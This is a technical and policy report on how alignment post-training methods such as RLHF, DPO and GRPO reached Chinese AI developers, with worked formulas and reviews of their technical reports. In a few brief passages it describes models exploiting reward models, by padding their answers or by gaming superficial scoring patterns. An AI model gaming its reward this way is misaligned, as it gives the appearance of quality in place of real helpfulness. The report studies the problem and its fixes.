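# How alignment methods reached Chinese AI developers: returnee researchers, papers and open models

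## The methods, the developers and the routes between them

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it to act as an assistant. In this second stage, called post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, give answers that people like and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers in American and British laboratories developed most post-training methods between 2017 and 2023, and Chinese companies now use them in models that come close to the best American ones.

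How the methods reached those companies matters for policy because different controls affect different routes. If people who studied or worked in the United States took the methods home with them, visa and hiring rules strongly affect how fast the methods spread. Refusing every visa applicant would barely slow the spread if it happened through published papers. The methods probably spread both ways, since a paper can give the algorithm, but someone who has run it knows which settings make it fail.

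### How post-training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the developer continues training the model on those answers, still by having it predict the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model can follow instructions. But good example answers are expensive to write, and become more so as models improve, whereas picking the better of two answers is fairly easy. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the Beijing company Zhipu and Tsinghua University trained the ChatGLM assistant, gives this as a reason for moving from examples to comparisons.

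Preference training starts from those comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

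where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), which turns any gap between scores into a probability. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1.0, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the prediction would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push much harder. Only the gap counts. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss, so a raw score means little on its own.

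Next the developer trains the SFT model against the reward model. The usual algorithm in early RLHF was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the model. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Averaged over prompts x and the model's own answers y, the objective to maximise is

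$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the SFT model. The second term penalizes drift from the SFT model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 1.2 but has become twenty times as probable as it was under the SFT model gets a total reward of only about 0.9. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preferences. For example, annotators tend to like long, well-structured answers, so a model trained on the score alone could learn to pad its answers.

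PPO is heavy to run. Hou and colleagues put the minimum for a model of 32 billion parameters at eight servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for two to three days. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with the fresh answers, by means of a piece of algebra. The model that maximises the objective above gives each answer its SFT probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a scaling factor for the prompt. Solving for r makes the reward equal to β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and in a comparison of two answers to one prompt that term cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

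$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. At the start π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β again at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. A team can run all this on a fixed file of comparisons, which makes DPO unusually easy to copy. Hou and colleagues used both algorithms, and thought methods of DPO's kind more efficient but possibly weaker.

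Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods to steer a model away from harmful answers. The developer adds refusals to the example answers, or adds comparisons that favour the harmless answer. The formulas do not define harm, so a company can adopt the method unchanged and apply local judgements about what is harmful. Zhipu's annotators had to look out for content that might provoke controversy as well as harmful and toxic content, and Chinese rules on generative AI add further requirements.

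Red-teaming tests a model for harmful behaviour that remains after training. Testers, or another model, write prompts meant to draw it out and record which ones work. The developer can report the failure rate, or use the failures in further safety fine-tuning.

These methods were developed between 2017 and 2023, and most of their history is public. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described training a reward model on people's choices between short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI researchers published PPO the same year. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI combined SFT, a reward model and PPO in the sequence above to make InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.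 Also in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and released the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in 2023.

So anyone with an internet connection could read how the method worked. But in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training method from its technical report on the model. Anything its staff learned from then on about making RLHF work at scale was much less likely to reach outsiders through a paper.

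### The developers

Most of the evidence concerns six companies.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* describes it as the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The flagship Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, is closed, and Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that smaller open versions will follow.
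- Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University. It put GLM-5.4 on sale to subscribers in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), and plans to release the weights once it has finished its safety work, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026).
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, shook the American stock market with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash in September, with a V4.1-Pro still to come, and updated Flash in October. Flash also carries heavy user traffic on Huawei's Ascend chips, as UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports.
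- Moonshot AI, another start-up, makes Kimi. On its Kimi blog the company presents K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the October launch that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, against 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a research team called Seed. It brought out the Seed 2.1 series in June 2026, for its Doubao assistant and for paying developers, as 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported.
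- Tencent, the company behind WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Tencent (2026) launched the latest, Hy4, on 4 November and promised to release its weights.

Several of these companies are now focusing on post-training. DeepSeek attributes part of V4.1-Flash's gains to larger-scale reinforcement learning. Tencent's Hunyuan team thinks Hy4 has the most room to improve in post-training and is investing heavily in reinforcement learning, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). Not all of this is alignment work. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* links the reinforcement learning behind the October update to building games and other software projects from scratch, which has little to do with what people prefer or what a model should refuse. Alibaba's recent work is closer to alignment. Mint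 reports that the company filtered offensive cyberattack capabilities out of part of Qwen4-Max's training data and added post-training protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

### Five routes and the traces they leave

People can carry a method from one employer to the next. Somebody who has trained reward models in California can move to Beijing and do it again, including the small decisions that never made it into a paper. The evidence for this route is where and when the person worked, on what, and whether they moved before the method appeared in the new employer's models. For example, ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026) reports that Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its AI platform development before the model came out, and he is now its chief AI scientist. He brought experience from OpenAI, but his move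 doesn't show that any given part of Hy4's post-training came with him, and Tencent would not have needed him for anything OpenAI had published by 2022. Career dates are better at ruling this route out, since a new hire can't have introduced a method that the company was already using.

Papers leave citations, and often borrowed equations and notation as well. Hou and colleagues cite the sources for InstructGPT, Anthropic's work, PPO and DPO, and treat InstructGPT's sequence as the standard that later work followed. Citations are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers cite the standard paper whether they learned the method from it or from a colleague. The ChatGLM account is more informative. It reports that building a practical system raised technical challenges the team had not known about, that most earlier studies had used small models or less compute-intensive forms of tuning,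 and that the team built its own framework from scratch. This suggests the team had the published outline and worked out the rest. Someone who had run large-scale PPO at OpenAI would presumably have warned them about some of these challenges, so the account is mild evidence that the method arrived through papers rather than people, at least at Zhipu and at that date.

Code, datasets and teaching are a third route, and they require less work from the recipient than a paper does. With a software library, a developer can run an algorithm by choosing a few settings. A public dataset saves months of annotation, and a course in Chinese lets students learn without having to read English. The evidence for this route is reuse, such as a library named in a repository, a dataset listed in a technical report, or a translated prompt that keeps the original's oddities. Such evidence is hard to explain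 any other way, but it is available only where a company discloses its tools or data.

Developers can acquire a model's behaviour through its open weights or its outputs. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, and on its architecture. Matching architecture or parameters can reveal this kind of borrowing. Meinhardt and colleagues add that few developers share their training data and post-training code along with the weights. A team that downloads a finished chat model therefore gets its conversational style and refusals without learning how its developer produced them.

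Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has the same limit but leaves different evidence. The student model may copy the teacher's behaviour by repeating its stock phrases, refusing in the same words, or giving the teacher's name as its own. These habits don't prove distillation, because the web is now full of text from ChatGPT and its rivals, and a model can pick them up from ordinary training data without anybody intending to copy.

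Independent invention is the hardest to establish. The best evidence is that a Chinese team published a method before anyone else, as DeepSeek did with its reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. If a similar method already existed abroad, a paper that cites no source for its method could mean that the team worked alone or that it did not credit earlier work. A team can also borrow one part of a system and invent another, for example by taking RLHF from California and devising its own fix for unstable rewards.

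A single developer often shows traces of several routes. An imaginary Chinese start-up in late 2023 might download Llama, fine-tune it on a translated American instruction dataset, have ChatGPT judge pairs of answers to save on annotators, and run DPO from the Stanford paper with somebody else's code. When the results are poor, it hires an engineer returning from Seattle to find out why. This training run uses four of the five routes, and also the fifth if the engineer's fix is new. The routes also overlap before they reach China. A doctoral student in the United States may help write a paper, release its code and later take a job in Shenzhen, where colleagues have already been using the code for a year.

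A simple count of traces would therefore tend to overstate the role of papers and datasets, because they leave written records and what a returnee passes on in conversation leaves almost none. A better test is to ask what would have happened if one route had been closed. Suppose a start-up could not hire its engineer from Seattle. If the routes are substitutes, the start-up reads more papers, tries more settings and finishes a few months late. If they are complements, so that a published recipe works well only for someone who has used it before, the start-up may be stuck for much longer, and the decision to grant or refuse a visa matters considerably.

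## Preference training as the Chinese developers describe it

Chinese developers publish technical reports on many of their models. These reports are the closest thing to a public record of how the companies learned preference training, because the teams name the papers they followed and sometimes describe the problems they ran into. The reports can help show whether a published description of a method is enough for a team to make it work for the first time.

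### The recipe and its sources

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described Alibaba's first Qwen models in September 2023. (Jinze Bai, the first author, is not the Bai who led Anthropic's 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness.) The team trained a reward model and then ran PPO, "following the approaches of" the InstructGPT paper and a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Most of the other work the report credits is also American. The natural, human style of the example conversations was inspired by InstructGPT, the format that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant came from OpenAI, and a step called preference model pretraining came from Anthropic's paper.

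That step reduces the need for careful comparisons, which are expensive. The developer first trains the reward model on a very large set of rougher comparisons, then on a smaller set from its own annotators. For this last stage, Alibaba sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for a mix of topics and difficulty levels. Qwen models of several sizes wrote the answers, annotators scored them against a guideline, and the team turned the scores into comparison pairs.

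The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. Guessing would get 50%.

| Test set | After pretraining | Final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers from before RLHF | 62.68% | 74.78% |
| Qwen, including answers from after RLHF | 61.62% | 69.71% |
| Anthropic helpful-base | 76.52% | 73.98% |
| Anthropic helpful-online | 65.43% | 64.57% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60% | 69.99% |

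Before the last stage, the reward model matched the choices of Anthropic's annotators much more often than those of Alibaba's own. The last stage raised agreement by 12 points on the first Qwen set and lowered it by 2.5 on Anthropic's. Bai and colleagues take the high starting scores as a sign that pretraining generalises to unfamiliar data. The team's account of the reward model doesn't name the pretraining comparisons, so they may instead have resembled Anthropic's. Either way, Alibaba could get the procedure from a paper but had to collect much of the preference information itself.

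Public reward models had a similar weakness in Chinese two years later. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, tested them on a new set of Chinese questions. The best open model picked the better answer in 94% of pairs on a standard English benchmark and in about 75% on the Chinese one. Some of that drop may come from harder questions rather than the language. The team then trained its own reward model on 37,618 human comparisons and a much larger set labelled by GPT-4o and filtered using the human ones. This model got 86% on prompts from public datasets and 83% on real users' instructions, although it had an advantage because the same team built the training data and the test.

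The Qwen report describes its PPO stage in the kind of detail a newcomer would want. PPO needs four models at once: the assistant in training, a frozen copy to measure its drift, the reward model, and a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will end up with. PPO reinforces answers that do better than predicted. Early predictions are poor, so PPO can easily reinforce the wrong things. Alibaba therefore trained only the value model for the first 50 steps, leaving the assistant unchanged. After that it sampled two answers per prompt, normalised the rewards using their running mean, and set β, the weight on the drift penalty, to 0.04. In the earlier example of an answer that had become twenty times as probable, this setting would take 0.12 off the reward instead of 0.3.

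But the report omits some details. The team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into PPO to reduce the "alignment tax", meaning the loss of other abilities during preference training. Bai and colleagues warn that giving this text too much weight interferes with alignment and that giving it too little hardly helps, but they give no number. A team working from the report would have to find the value by trial and error, with a training run for each trial.

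### Problems the recipe left open

In their April 2024 paper on ChatGLM, Hou and colleagues write more about what went wrong. They trained Zhipu's reward model on 221,866 comparisons after removing ties and cycles (cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

The team first dealt with annotators' preference for long answers. It grouped pairs of answers into buckets by their difference in length, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. Suppose the longer answer wins 700 times and loses 300 times in the bucket for differences of 100 to 150 tokens. Dropping 400 of the wins leaves 300 of each, so within that bucket the reward model can no longer do better than chance by picking the longer answer. Narrower buckets remove more of the bias.

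This only partly worked. The average answer from the 32-billion-parameter model still grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. In the 6-billion-parameter model, PPO made answers slightly shorter, while DPO lengthened them from 255 tokens to 428.

Unstable scores were another problem. The reward-model loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so nothing stops both from wandering off together. Hou and colleagues added a second loss:

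$$r_{\text{preferred}}^2 + r_{\text{rejected}}^2$$

This comes to 1.48 for scores of 1.2 and 0.2, but more than 20,000 for scores of 101.2 and 100.2, which have the same gap. Training therefore pulls the scores towards zero, while the original loss keeps the preferred answer's score higher.

Even with stable scores, the reward model was more generous on some tasks than on others. Suppose it gives a typical story 2.0 and a typical solution to a maths problem −1.0. During PPO, the assistant writes a story that scores 2.1 and a solution that scores 0.0. On the raw scores the story looks far better, though it is barely an improvement on the usual story, and the solution is a big improvement on the usual solution. Hou and colleagues had the model write one reference answer to each prompt in advance, and subtracted its score:

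$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The story now gets a reward of 0.1 and the solution 1.0, before the drift penalty. At the start of training, the new answers and the reference answers come from almost the same model, so rewards begin near zero. The reward rose in much the same way in a test without the subtraction, so the subtraction seems to have made the start steadier rather than raised the final score. According to the text, the run without the subtraction drifted less from the SFT model, "as expected", but this looks like a slip.

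Zhipu also filtered its prompts. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts whose answers all got about the same reward, because PPO learns little when the rewards barely differ.

After PPO, the assistant no longer called itself ChatGLM, as it had learned to do during SFT. It introduced itself as "an AI assistant", and it sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other software must be able to read. A reward model that scores the overall quality of an answer can easily miss a wrong name or a missing bracket. So at each training step, Hou and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on a small number of human-written answers to this kind of prompt. This loss is computed on every token. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 2.3, and training raises the probability again.

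The engineering was harder to learn from a paper. PPO alternates between generating answers and updating the model, and generation took more than 80% of the training time. Developers often use pipeline parallelism, which splits a large model so that successive layers sit on different chips. This works well for processing a lot of text at once, but when the model generates one token at a time, chips stand idle waiting for one another. Zhipu therefore split the work in other ways for PPO. The team could keep pipeline parallelism for DPO, which uses existing answers. Hou and colleagues found public PPO software too slow for training all the parameters of a large model.

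The published recipes had left out less of this than the Zhipu paper's talk of "unprecedented challenges" suggests. The InstructGPT paper had already described shifting all rewards by a constant so that human-written answers average zero. Zhipu's subtraction refines that by using a different shift for each prompt. The InstructGPT paper also described mixing pretraining text into PPO to stop the model losing abilities, which is close to Zhipu's remedy for forgetting, and others had written about the bias towards length. A careful reader could therefore have found an outline of most of the fixes. It would have been harder to learn from published work which problems would turn up in a large Chinese chat service, how much each one mattered, and how to make PPO run at a tolerable speed. Zhipu apparently learned these things from its own experience.

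Zhipu still got preference training to work, which is some evidence that papers can substitute for returnee researchers. The extra time and computing this took can't be estimated from the paper.

### How much the training helped

Zhipu's human evaluation used 400 Chinese instructions. Two annotators per instruction compared answers from the PPO and SFT models, and could call a tie. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, SFT won 15% and 55% were ties. The "15% more wins" in the paper's abstract is therefore a lead of 15 percentage points. PPO won two-thirds of the comparisons that were not ties. Its lead was largest in creative writing, at 40% to 8%, but was only 16% to 14% in mathematics.

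In a similar test, Alibaba had three annotators rank answers to 300 Chinese instructions. Bai and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter RLHF model clearly beat both SFT models but fell behind GPT-4. They show the win rates only as a bar chart. Each company used its own questions and annotators, so the tests are better evidence that preference training improved each model than they are for comparing the companies.

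The reward models were not very accurate. Zhipu's larger one agreed with carefully checked human judgements 65% of the time, and its smaller one 59%. Meta had reported about 64% for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model on a different test, so Zhipu had roughly matched an American developer at this step. Both results were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Hou and colleagues also think that preferences lean towards style and format rather than careful reasoning, which would explain the poor results in mathematics.

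### From human comparisons to model judges

DeepSeek started with DPO, which takes less computation than PPO. Its *DeepSeek LLM* report came out in January 2024, the year after the Stanford team introduced DPO, and Hou and colleagues list results for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model with and without it. On AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, DPO raised the model's overall score from 6.43 to 6.69. Its role-play score rose from 6.91 to 7.83, while logical reasoning fell from 5.79 to 5.41. Zhipu's 32-billion-parameter model improved about as much with DPO, from 6.37 to 6.68, and reached 6.75 with PPO. The two companies had applied the same published formula to different models and data, and both got a modest improvement. Some of it may come from longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to give higher marks.

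Both companies' scores also suggest that preference training did little for logic. Alibaba responded, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by using DPO on tasks where a computer can check the result. The SFT model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction-following. Answers that passed the checks, for example by matching a known solution or running correctly, became the preferred examples, and those that failed became the rejected ones. After further review by people and software, Alibaba had about 150,000 pairs. It still used Stanford's formula, but in many of these pairs the preferred answer was simply the correct one.

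Alibaba then used a reward model for qualities that are harder to check. Its labellers judged truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias. Conciseness was a sensible criterion, given what Zhipu had found about length. People and automated systems both labelled pairs of answers, and the company then trained the assistant with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, using eight answers to each question. It started with the questions whose answers varied most in score, much as Zhipu had dropped questions whose answers scored nearly the same. By the end of 2024, Alibaba was combining an American method with one from a Chinese competitor, drawing on published sources for both.

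Zhipu had changed its approach too by February 2026, when it published *GLM-5*. It trains the model for reasoning and for work as an agent, and then for general conversation. In the reasoning stage, it removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model to speed up training. In the conversation stage, it combines three kinds of reward. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. A trained reward model gives consistent scores, but the model being trained can learn to exploit superficial patterns in its scoring. A generative reward model, a language model that evaluates the answer, is harder to exploit but less consistent. Zhipu also adds answers by expert human writers, because it found that models trained only on model-written answers drift into a wordy, formulaic style.

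DeepSeek has moved furthest from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the reward model that returns a single number. For tasks without a checkable answer, the company writes rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a letter of condolence might include mentioning the person who died and avoiding stock phrases. The assistant itself judges the answers, and DeepSeek trains it by reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer. Moonshot had done something similar for Kimi K2 in 2025, with the model comparing its own answers against written rubrics. According to DeepSeek, its approach needs only a small number of human annotations. The description doesn't give the number or include the rubrics, whereas Hou and colleagues gave an exact count of their comparisons and set out what annotators had to look for.

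Zhipu and DeepSeek both finish with on-policy distillation. The teachers here are the company's own models, so this is different from copying a competitor. The student writes an answer, and at each token a teacher supplies the probability that it would have given to the same token. In Zhipu's version, the reward for the token is

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}}$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 1.1 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −1.4. Zhipu uses earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to recover skills that later stages had damaged. This is the same forgetting problem that arose with ChatGLM. DeepSeek merges more than ten specialist models this way, but compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary because it found the single-token version noisy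 and unstable.

### What citations can prove

Researchers cite the standard paper even when they learned the method from a colleague, so a citation shows only that somebody on the team knew the paper. Technical reports have no standard way to credit what a new colleague explained in conversation, and if that knowledge was confidential, the company would have good reason not to mention it.

Some public sources also go uncited. Bai and colleagues cite nobody when they describe mixing pretraining text into PPO, though the technique and much of the wording match the InstructGPT paper, which they cite elsewhere. Wen and colleagues adopt Zhipu's squared-score loss and credit Hou and colleagues for it. They also use a simpler version of Zhipu's buckets, balancing their data so that longer answers don't win too often, but cite other work on length bias for this. They had clearly read the ChatGLM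 paper, but they may have thought this step too obvious to need a credit, or they may have come up with it themselves.

The teams credit some informal sources. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu cites the online documentation for Anthropic's Claude as the first source of interleaved thinking, in which a model reasons before each answer and each use of a tool. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek credits on-policy distillation partly to a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. These credits make it a little less likely that the companies are hiding heavy reliance on public Western work, but they aren't evidence about what the companies learned privately.

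The problems that teams report are better evidence. Alibaba and Zhipu both had to stop PPO from going wrong in its first steps. Alibaba trained the value model alone for 50 steps and normalised the rewards, while Zhipu subtracted the score of a reference answer and found that it needed no normalisation. If both had hired people who knew OpenAI's internal recipe, their solutions would probably have been more alike. I put only modest weight on this, because companies choose what to publish, and an honest paper could still leave out fixes that came from a former OpenAI employee.

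Going further would require knowing who did the work and where they had worked before. The Qwen report lists its authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who built the RLHF system.

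## Training methods devised in China and used abroad

Since 2024, Chinese developers have published several training methods of their own, and teams in the United States, Europe and Singapore have used some of them. Most of these methods are for training models to reason, and few have much to do with safety.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best known of these methods. GRPO is PPO without the value model, which is usually about as large as the assistant. The value model is also hard to train because it has to predict, at every token, a score that the reward model normally gives only to the complete answer.

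GRPO replaces those predictions with a comparison. The assistant writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.27, so GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Two months later, Zhipu published a method that follows a similar principle by subtracting a reference answer's score. Zhipu's reference stayed fixed, whereas GRPO's average rises as the assistant improves.

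GRPO saves a lot of memory by dropping the value model. In a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores gradients and running averages, while a frozen model takes 2. With 7 billion parameters per model, PPO's four models would need roughly 252 gigabytes and GRPO's three would need 140, not counting the memory for the text. But GRPO requires generating more text. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, while Alibaba's first PPO runs had sampled two.

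DeepSeek tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using about 144,000 questions. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese school test, although the training questions were in English. Shao and colleagues found that the model had become more reliable but not much more capable. When it answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right didn't improve. They compared GRPO with simpler methods rather than with PPO, so the saving in memory is better established than any gain in accuracy over PPO.

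### How new it was, and who wrote it

Much of GRPO came from OpenAI. GRPO takes its limit on the size of each update from PPO, and Shao and colleagues took their formula for the drift penalty from a blog post by John Schulman, PPO's lead author.

The group average also had a precedent. In 2019, Kool, van Hoof and Welling in Amsterdam proposed comparing each sample with the average of the others, a method now called RLOO. In the example above, RLOO would compare the answer that scored 0.9 with an average of 0.37, a gap of 0.53. That is four-thirds of GRPO's gap of 0.4, and the ratio is the same for the other three answers, so the two methods differ mainly in GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its PPO-style limit on updates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that, without that limit, GRPO is RLOO applied to a transformed reward. Shao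 and colleagues don't cite the Amsterdam paper. They may have had the idea independently or left out a credit. Either way, GRPO looks more like a well-chosen combination than a wholly new algorithm.

DeepSeekMath came mostly from researchers trained in China, as far as their careers are public. Three of its four core contributors, Zhihong Shao of Tsinghua University and Peiyi Wang and Qihao Zhu of Peking University, did the work as interns at DeepSeek. The fourth, Daya Guo, had taken his doctorate in a joint programme between Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou and Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. He had therefore worked in an American company's laboratory without leaving China, and a visa rule would not have affected that. Still, Chinese students improved on an American algorithm here with no returnee in an obvious leading role.

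### What the published recipe left out

DeepSeek's R1 made GRPO famous. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained the experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to its pretrained V3 model without first training it on example answers. The rewards depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

A team from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong then tried to get similar results from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In *DAPO* (2025), the team reports that plain GRPO brought the model to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of the R1 paper. It found several faults in its own run and repaired them one after another:

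| Training setup | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper limit on updates | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + drop prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

The first fix deals with answers that hit the length limit. The team had been penalizing these even when the reasoning was sound, which made the reward noisy. The team later brought back a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed.

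The upper limit on updates restricts rare tokens most. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Common tokens therefore displace rare ones, and the model's answers become nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%.

Dropping uninformative questions helped most in this sequence. If all 16 answers to a question are right, each answer's score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. This happens more often as the model improves. Like Zhipu before it, the team dropped such questions, and it kept sampling until it had a full batch of questions that each had both right and wrong answers.

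The small steps in the table are weak evidence. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one or two percentage points is less than one problem, and the gain from each fix may depend on the order in which they were added. The overall gap is more interesting. With plain GRPO, a capable team scored 17 points below DeepSeek, which suggests that the R1 paper was not enough by itself to reproduce its result. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, had the missing knowledge, so a returnee from California could hardly have supplied it. The team closed the gap by experiment and published in March 2025, less than two months after R1, though it may have started earlier. It also released its data and its code, which was built on the open-source library verl.

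### Biases that later users found

Four days after the DAPO paper, a group at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore published its own criticism of GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified two biases in the GRPO formula.

One bias comes from how GRPO averages the loss, first over the tokens of each answer and then over answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the lengthening of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's wrong answers were longer than its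 right ones under GRPO's averaging, as expected.

DeepSeek may not have introduced this fault. Liu and colleagues found that several popular PPO programs used the same averaging before GRPO appeared. They guess that programmers carried the averaging over from pretraining, where it does no harm because all the texts have the same length.

The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If a model gets half the answers to a question right, with rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it gets seven of eight right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by this smaller number makes the advantages larger. With very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin√p instead of p, the chance of a right answer. The slope of that function is

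$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%. A small improvement on a question that the model almost always gets right thus counts five times as much as the same improvement on an evenly balanced one. Very hard questions get the same extra weight.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 43.3%, training on eight A100 chips for 27 hours. They warn that Alibaba may have pretrained these models on questions paired with answers, which may make them an unusually favourable starting point. But according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), their correction also makes updates noisier.

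Another problem remains after the correction. Suppose a model solves a question 10% of the time and writes eight answers. It learns nothing from groups with no right answer, and the average success rate in the other groups is about 18%, so a right answer looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives a general proof of this kind of bias and shows that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it. A related error comes from estimating the average from the same few answers. *SocialRL* (2026) finds that this error is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group.

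### Models as their own judges

These methods work best where a computer can check the answer. For everything else, DeepSeek and Moonshot had the model judge itself.

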